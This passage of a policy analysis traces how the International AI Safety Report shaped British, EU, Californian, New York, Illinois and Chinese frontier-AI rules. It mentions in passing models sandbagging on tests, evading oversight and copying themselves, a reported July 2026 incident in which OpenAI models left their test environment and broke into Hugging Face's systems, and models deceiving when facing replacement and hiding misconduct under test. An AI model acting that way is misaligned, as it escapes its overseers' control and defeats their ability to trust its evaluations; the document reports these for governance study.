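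Neither the committee's summary nor its introduction mentions the International AI Safety Report. The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to redress. The 2025 edition has sections on bias and privacy that would have been useful to the committee, but the 2026 edition, which was current when the committee published, covers neither. Bengio and colleagues avoided duplicating other work by narrowing the scope, but they also gave people who worry about AI's present effects on rights less reason to read the report.

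In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised concerns much closer to those in the International AI Safety Report. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party. The committee praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents.

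The committee identified ten gaps in British policy and made recommendations on each. It found that before a model's release, Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal right of access for testers, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no requirement for evidence that the model is safe, and too little control over how companies train and use it internally. It also found that companies do not have to report incidents, that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and that safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases. The last two gaps concern compensation for people harmed by AI and protection for whistleblowers.

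To fill these gaps, the committee wanted ministers to combine five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together and invited evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure the convention in 2027. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply was not due until January.

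The committee's central claim is that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". Bengio had said almost the same in February, when he called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". But the committee cited its own witnesses for the claim. Its summary does not mention the International AI Safety Report, and the other sources for its opening paragraphs include the OECD and a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. Select committees usually build their case on the evidence they take, so this one probably chose its sources out of habit rather than as a judgement on Bengio's work.

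### Science without a law

The British government arguably supported the scientific work but postponed legislation. AISI has £66 million a year, more than a hundred technical staff and access to leading models before release. The secretariat produced the report's second edition on time. Yet more than two years after the King's Speech, companies developing frontier models still had none of the binding safety duties Labour had promised.

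A more generous reading is that adopting the word "security" saved both the institute and the report. In February 2025, AI safety was out of favour in Paris and distrusted in Washington, but few politicians would oppose protection from terrorists and hackers. The new name may well have made AISI easier to defend, and its staff continued to study loss of control after the change.

The evidence that the institute needed saving is weaker. A month before the renaming, ministers were still promising a frontier AI law, and the bill they were drafting was expected to make AISI more independent. Before Kyle went to Munich, they had also promised to keep the secretariat going. The American institute had a similar change of name, but it still had a small budget and was told to stop publishing its reviews. The British institute was protected mainly by money and the support of successive ministers.

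Treating AI risk as a matter of national security may also have made it easier for ministers to put off the law, because they can respond with money for cyber defence, an incident team and more testing without confronting the companies. Narayan announced measures of this kind in September. The business committee considered the same incidents and also respected AISI, but concluded that the government needed legal powers over developers.

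## The European Union: the report and the rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union already had a frontier AI law when British ministers put off theirs. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six months before the 2025 edition was published, so the 2025 edition can't have prompted it. But legislators had left the detailed rules for the most capable models to a later Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The 2025 edition came out while they were drafting it, and Bengio was one of the drafters.

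### How the AI Act treats the most capable models

Under the Act, every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission can add other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

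Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against hackers.

The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 to show companies one way to carry out these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

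### The report in the drafts

Nearly a thousand people were due to discuss the first draft in November 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). On 19 December, the chairs of the drafting groups published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). It explained how they had chosen the risks that every signatory would have to assess. One consideration was "coverage", meaning that major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk. The four examples given were the interim version of the International AI Safety Report and frameworks from the G7, a UN advisory body and the OECD.

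This comes close to instrumental use, because the drafters named the report as a standard for deciding what a rule would cover. The case is still modest, since coverage was one of ten considerations and a risk missing from the report could have qualified through the other frameworks. Bengio was also helping to write a document that cited his own work.

The second draft required providers to consider five risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination to an optional list. The 2025 edition had included biased output among the well-established harms a few weeks earlier.

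Campaigners used the report against this change. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that the 2025 edition counted privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks. The chairs had made privacy optional and left out the environment. The AI Act defines systemic risks differently, as risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, which weakens the comparison.

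Later that month, organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), accused the drafters of departing from an international consensus and quoted the 2025 edition on scams, sexual images and bias. The signatories also wrote that the report "recommends methods" for dealing with such risks, although its writers are not allowed to make policy recommendations.

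The chairs partly accommodated these critics. The final chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks, including discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. The letter may have helped, but members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also complained about the draft, and they had more influence.

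The final chapter does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although it does name a RAND study on protecting models from theft as an example of relevant guidance. It no longer names the four frameworks listed in December and says only that "international approaches", a phrase from the Act, were taken into account.

### The four compulsory risks

Every signatory has to assess four "specified systemic risks", and all four have a counterpart in the 2025 edition.

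| Compulsory risk in the Code | Group in the 2025 edition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malicious use | The report concentrates on biological and chemical attacks |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | The Code is limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | The Code adds the manipulation of powerful decision-makers |
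| Loss of control | Malfunctions | The Code refers to people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model |

None of the four compulsory "systemic risks" comes from the report's own group of systemic risks, such as job losses and market concentration. The drafters didn't choose by strength of evidence either. They made loss of control compulsory, though it was the most disputed risk in the 2025 edition, but not scams, sexual deepfakes or bias, which were among the best established.

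The AI Act is a better explanation for the Code's list of risks than the report is. Recital 110, part of the Act's introduction, names weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, disinformation and problems of control. Parliament approved that text in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out. Its phrase "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. The Code and the report therefore resemble each other partly because both go back to what governments agreed in November 2023.

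Recital 110 also lists bias and discrimination, so it can't explain why the chairs made them optional. The chairs argued that systemic risks had to arise from a model's advanced capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with discrimination. CDT replied that a model's reach also matters, and cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

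### From a disputed risk to a duty

Rules can deal with risks that experts disagree about, such as loss of control. A rule that treated loss of control as either likely or implausible would have been hard to defend.

Samwald and colleagues avoided the choice by making companies look for evidence. For every model in the class, a signatory must write scenarios of how people might lose control of it. The company gathers outside information, for example through a literature review, and then tests the model for abilities such as evading oversight, copying itself and automating AI research. The testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and they must allow for the possibility that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company has searched and found none or can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier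 one.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the model with risk tiers it set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable once a safety margin is added for weak tests and failing safeguards, the company may not go ahead. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withhold its release. It must send its reasons to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the release date.

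This is a practical answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies have to act when a model shows dangerous abilities, without anyone having to settle beforehand whether one will. The drafters didn't need the report for this idea, because they based it on the precautionary principle, which the second draft traced to an EU treaty. That draft, which came out a month before the report's 2025 edition, also included risk tiers, outside assessment and monitoring after release.

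The procedure's main weakness is that each company sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. In December 2024 the chairs wanted tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, but they dropped this from the final text. Two companies could therefore find the same abilities in their models, reach different decisions, and each document good reasons for its own.

### Why the two texts agree

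Bengio himself may be one reason. He chaired Working Group 3, on technical ways of reducing risk, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 edition. Working Group 2, which covered risk assessment under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, was mainly responsible for the compulsory risks. But the chairs of all three safety groups presented the chapter jointly, so Bengio could still have influenced that work. The second draft's "loss of human oversight" later became "loss of control", the report's term, which may reflect his influence.

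The Commission appointed the chairs about nine months before they finished the Code, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Bengio had published the interim report before his appointment, and it may have helped him get the post. If so, the report influenced the Code through the choice of a chair, but this wouldn't show that anyone changed a rule because of a finding.

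The influence of AI companies is better documented. In notes to the third draft, quoted in the campaigners' letter, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance easy by using an approach that "many companies are already using". They cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the draft's measures in detail with leading companies' existing commitments. According to the letter, only one of the company policies seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material. The companies' example, unlike the report, therefore helps to explain why the chairs made it optional to consider discrimination.

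Company policies also became more common while the Code was being drafted. Bengio noted in the report's second key update that the number of developers with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Some companies may have written theirs because the Code was coming, so the Code and the policies probably influenced each other.

Without the International AI Safety Report, the Code would probably have covered the same four risks and followed much the same procedure. The report's best-documented contribution is a supporting reference in one draft of the Code. It is impossible to separate what the report's writers contributed in person from what they had already published.

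The report could still play a larger part. When signatories look for new risks, they have to consider information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could presumably endorse the report, and signatories would then have to consider each new edition.

The Code may also produce evidence for future editions of the report. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 working days. These findings could replace some of what CAISI no longer publishes in the United States. The companies' own risk reports are less useful to Bengio's team, because the AI Office receives them in full while the public gets a summary only where one is needed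 to assess or reduce a risk. CDT had objected to similar wording in the third draft because it made secrecy the default.

### The Digital Omnibus

The political turn towards investment reached Brussels too. Von der Leyen had announced her investment plan in Paris, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI passed its first reading on 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). It took effect on 27 July, as Cooley, another law firm, recorded. The main results were:

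- **Stand-alone high-risk systems:** The rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- **High-risk systems inside regulated products:** The rules will apply from 2 August 2028.
- **Labelling:** Companies with content generators already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). New generators had to comply from 2 August.
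- **New bans:** Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.
- **General-purpose models:** The duties that had applied since August 2025 remained, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the law as a broad pause on regulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law even expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

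Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses had worried about the August deadline because they lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. That was a respectable reason for the delay, but developers of frontier models already had the Code. The drafters also expected the systemic risk rules to cover only a small number of companies, so suspending those rules would have done little for most European businesses. These reasons are enough to explain why the model rules stayed in place, and there is no sign that the report protected them.

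The delay weakens the chairs' case for treating discrimination as an optional risk. In March 2025 they had argued that other laws dealt better with such risks, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, but the Omnibus postponed many of those rules by 16 months. Biased hiring tools are a well-established kind of harm, and the Act's main safeguards will not apply to them until the end of 2027. The new bans, however, support the chairs' case, since they cover sexual deepfakes, a harm that was just as well established in the 2025 edition.

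### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and order a company to correct a fault or take the model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Neither the US federal government nor the British government has comparable powers over frontier developers, though California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with some similar duties.

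The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AISI has far more technical staff but no legal right to inspect anything.

An incident in July had already raised doubts about the reporting rules. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a corporate blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the Code, which OpenAI had signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so a blog post could easily have come out first even if OpenAI met the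 deadline.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were harder to answer than the title suggests. The AI Office has also opened complaint channels for the public and for businesses that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

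The Commission enforces the rules for models, and national governments have a smaller part in them. Their representatives met the Code's chairs during the drafting. Six member states, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, also had nominees on Bengio's panel, so some governments could follow both the Code and the report. Member states share responsibility for enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which national authority would be its point of contact.

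Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

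## California, New York and Illinois: state laws on frontier AI

Three American states have imposed duties on frontier AI developers similar to some of the EU's, while the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December, and Illinois in July 2026. The link to the International AI Safety Report is clearest in California, where legislators set out to implement a policy report that drew heavily on the 2025 edition.

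### A veto and a working group

In 2024, California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes him in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its July analysis of the bill that followed.

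Newsom asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on developers' expertise but lets outsiders check their claims.

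### Twelve mentions in one chapter

Bommasani and colleagues name the International AI Safety Report twelve times, once in a footnote. They mostly use a shortened form of its older title, but their reference list gives the 2025 edition. It is their main source on AI's abilities and risks at the time. They take from it a definition of artificial general intelligence, a list of models' abilities and limits, the three groups of risk, and the distinction between well-established harms and risks with "unclear but growing evidence". In the 2025 edition, the most worried experts expected society-wide harm within a few years, but the California version mistakenly has "within the next few months".

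All twelve mentions are in the introductory chapter. In the later chapters, which contain the recommendations, Bommasani and colleagues argue mainly from history and from studies of the AI industry. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, and oil companies publicly played down their own accurate climate forecasts, so the working group wanted independent checks on what AI developers say. It also cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

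After quoting the evidence dilemma in full, Bommasani and colleagues write that "the evidence gaps motivate our exploration" of three mechanisms: public disclosure by developers, access to models for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Their recommendations on protecting whistleblowers and on which companies a law should cover have other support.

A government that doesn't know whether to restrict AI can sensibly start by requiring companies to produce the evidence it lacks. The working group cited two papers for this idea of "evidence-generating policy", one of them by several of its own members. The idea did not come from the International AI Safety Report.

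Four of the 23 people who wrote the California report, including Bommasani, had also contributed to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. This overlap makes it hard to separate the influence of the international report from that of the people who wrote it, as with the EU's Code of Practice.

By June 2025, the working group also had newer evidence. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group relied largely on the companies' own publications for such recent evidence.

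### How the report reached legislators

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he rewrote it to incorporate the working group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

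The Assembly's privacy committee gave the International AI Safety Report a prominent place in its July analysis. On the first page, it set out critics' view that there was too little evidence to justify regulation, and answered with Bengio's description of the evidence dilemma. Later, it cited the 2025 edition by page on AI agents, computing power, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also described Newsom's veto as a call to address "the evidence dilemma", although he does not use the phrase in the passages the committee quotes.

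The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used a term from the report to explain to legislators what they were deciding, which is one of the clearest examples of conceptual use by any government. It quoted the dilemma in full, including the warning against acting too early, which supports the critics. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the committee removed the quotation from the opening but kept it in the body.

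The legislature's findings, which open the act, mention the working group and its policy report but not the International AI Safety Report, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators copied five of the working group's eight principles almost word for word. The sixth principle named whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information as key instruments of transparency, but legislators left the evaluations out of the corresponding finding.

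The July version of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, which the committee had added to implement the working group's advice. Legislators later removed the audits to meet opponents' objections. The committee's list of the final bill's provisions also includes no legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Disclosure and incident reporting therefore became law, but researchers' access, the third mechanism that the working group had tied to the evidence dilemma, did not.

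### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk and decides whether to release a model. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outsiders took part in them. It sends summaries of risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

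California's legislators set no standard for the frameworks, so each company decides which risks are acceptable. This is much as it is under the EU's Code, but California has no equivalent of the AI Office to demand changes. Companies may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the law can cost them up to $1 million.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, although Bommasani and colleagues had written that broader coverage might improve accountability. The working group based its case for these protections on existing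 employment laws and a 2024 open letter from AI company staff, so nothing connects this part of SB 53 to the International AI Safety Report.

### From the evidence dilemma to the 15-day rule

Incident reporting is the part of SB 53 that can be followed most fully from the 2025 edition to a legal duty.

| Step | Content | Link to the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | Governments must often decide about AI risks without much evidence | |
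| California policy report, introduction | Quotes the dilemma and gives evidence gaps as a motive for studying incident reporting | Documented by a citation |
| California policy report, chapter on incidents | Recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Partly inferred: this chapter does not cite the 2025 edition |
| SB 53, section 22757.13 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days; the public may report them too | Documented: the September analysis says the amendments "incorporate this recommendation" |

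The introduction is only weakly linked to the recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues say that the evidence gaps motivated them, and there is no reason to doubt it. But their chapter on incidents builds on a 2023 proposal by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, and some of the same people wrote both. The EU's AI Act had also made reporting serious incidents compulsory. The 2025 edition therefore gave the working group another argument for a measure that some of its members already supported. Neither report proposed the 15-day deadline. Developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

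Few events will qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on the deception rule.

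SB 53 may produce less evidence for scientists than the working group had hoped, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. Bengio's team could learn from it how common serious incidents are, but not which models were involved.

### How a phrase became a finding

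The definition of catastrophic risk has a different history. In SB 53 it means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
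- evade the control of its developer or user.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues named "large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and loss of control as risks for which evidence was still emerging. The working group repeated the list, citing them. Wiener then quoted part of it, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", in his statement for the July analysis. He credited the working group but shortened its phrase "unclear but growing evidence" to "growing evidence". In the act, the legislature expressed concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave as examples the same three risks Wiener had quoted.

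The wording almost certainly comes from the International AI Safety Report, whose categories of risk include "malicious uses" and "malfunctions". The list in the statute does not name its source, and it leaves out the effects on jobs and the report's warning that the evidence was unclear.

The report may have influenced only how legislators explained their choice of legal definition, not the definition itself. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already listed much the same dangers, so legislators had that list before Bengio published any of the report.

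They also left out most of the harms for which the 2025 edition had the firmest evidence, such as scams and sexual deepfakes, because these would rarely kill anyone or cost $1 billion in a single incident. The EU's drafters had made a similar choice. The choice is easier to defend in SB 53 because the law mainly requires disclosure, which is most useful where the evidence is weak.

### SB 1047 and the companies' promises

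The International AI Safety Report may have had little influence on SB 53, since most of the bill is older than the report's 2025 edition. SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, already had the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, safety protocols, whistleblower protection and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The committee wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". It did not include the International AI Safety Report in that list, although it had cited it throughout.

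At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature described such frameworks as an established industry practice that some developers followed inconsistently. The bill made this practice a legal duty, which helps explain why Anthropic supported it even though the company would have to comply. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

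SB 53 reuses parts of SB 1047 but asks different things of developers. SB 1047 would have banned the release of some models and set up a state board to oversee the rules. SB 53 has no such ban or board, and relies on companies disclosing what they do. The working group recommended this kind of approach, partly because of the evidence dilemma, but the veto is a simpler explanation for the change. The governor had rejected the stricter bill and asked for more evidence four months before the 2025 edition came out, and Wiener needed his signature. SB 53 would probably have looked much the same without the International AI Safety Report, though its supporters would have had a weaker reply to critics who said they were acting too soon.

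The act requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by January 2027 and every year after that, on whether the definitions of frontier models and developers still fit technological developments, the scientific literature and international standards. Officials could reasonably use later editions of the report for this, including the 2026 one.

### New York's RAISE Act

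State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This was five weeks after the 2025 edition and two weeks before California's working group published its draft, so the bill's first version can't have been based on the California report.

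The sponsors' side did cite the International AI Safety Report. The background section of the New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* gives the same list of risks that Wiener's statement drew on, but names the report. It says the report "warned that near-future AI systems may result in" these harms, which overstates the finding, since contributors to the 2025 edition disagreed about the timing. Another press release on the New York State Senate website, urging the state to finish the job, repeats the warning. It also quotes the California policy report on how long the chance to regulate might last, but calls it only "one recent report".

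The press releases use the report symbolically, mentioning it as general background without tying it to a particular duty. They show that the sponsors thought the report's name would help the bill, but not that anyone drafted a clause because of it.

The final law also differs from the bill the legislature passed in June. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the June version would have required outside audits, banned the release of models with "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $30 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it substantially. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers would have to publish frameworks that meet standard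 criteria and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.

The amended act is much closer to SB 53, but New York went further on enforcement. The state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules and must report on AI safety every year (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

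### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

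The main addition in Illinois is the audit that California had dropped. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). They will be annual, and the duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Outside checks are a reasonable response to one of the firmest findings in both editions, that methods for testing and controlling models are unreliable. But Illinois legislators need not have got the idea from Bengio's report, because SB 1047 had included such checks in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues mention Illinois and New York bills with annual audits that were under discussion before June 2025.

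Legislators have clearly copied from other states. Several findings in a separate Illinois bill from the same session repeat those of California's SB 53 almost word for word. An idea from the International AI Safety Report could reach Illinois this way even if no one there had read the report.

The reasons Illinois politicians gave for SB 315 do not depend on the report either. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*). Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing such laws but had been unwilling to (Daily Herald).

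| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Dropped before passage | In the June 2025 bill, not in the final law | Every year from 2028 |
| Best evidence of a link to the report | Policy report and committee analyses | Press releases | Provisions modelled on the other two laws |

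### Federal attempts to override the states

Members of Congress tried to stop such laws before any of the three states had passed one. They were debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the working group published its final report in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. On 11 December, Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

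The case for a single national law is reasonable because developers sell the same model in every state. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a patchwork of state rules would burden companies, and wanted states to align their laws and leave room for federal action that offered comparable protection. But they pointed out that weak federal rules on tobacco had overridden stronger state ones and harmed public health. They did not take this argument from the International AI Safety Report.

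Governors made the simpler argument that somebody had to act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the bill when he signed it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Pritzker made much the same complaint about Congress.

It is unclear whether either side in Washington used the report. Their dispute was mostly about which government should act, which the report does not address. The report's evidence dilemma is about when governments should act, though each side could have quoted the half of it that suited them.

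California's legislators tried to limit the conflict in advance. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. The federal government does not yet require frontier developers to report incidents. California and Illinois have barred their cities and counties from regulating frontier AI.

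## China: support for the report and its own safety documents

China is on the list of countries in both editions of the report, including the 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back. Over the same two years, Chinese officials and party writers began to discuss loss of control more openly, the risk on which the report's contributors disagreed most. The Chinese documents offer little evidence that the report prompted this change, because most of what they contain on the subject comes from older or domestic sources.

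### China's part in the report

The Chinese government's nominee to the report's panel is Zeng Yi, a professor of AI who also works on ethics and safety. The 2025 edition lists him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he was still on the UK government's list of panel members in July 2025. The 2026 edition names the countries but not their nominees. Zeng is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a board member of China's National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). He is a scientist rather than an official, but he was well placed to pass on what he learned from the panel.

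Other Chinese experts contributed more. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers on both editions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, helped to write both. The developer Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition lists no Chinese company among its reviewers. In the United States, by contrast, companies stayed involved although the government left.

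### Silence from officials

Zeng had a good opportunity to promote the findings in China on 9 January 2026, when the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published his conversation with one of its commentators, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng named loss of control and failed alignment, meaning AI whose goals diverge from human values, as the core risks. He said that mainstream models had used deception when faced with replacement and had hidden misconduct when they detected a test.

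The 2026 edition described the same problem with tests less than four weeks later. But Zeng mentioned only the UN's scientific panel and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, not the report whose drafts he had been nominated to review. Much of his argument was also his own. He described superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness, and thought the safest kind would develop empathy and altruism by itself. He added that it would be better to slow down a little and get the foundations of safety right.

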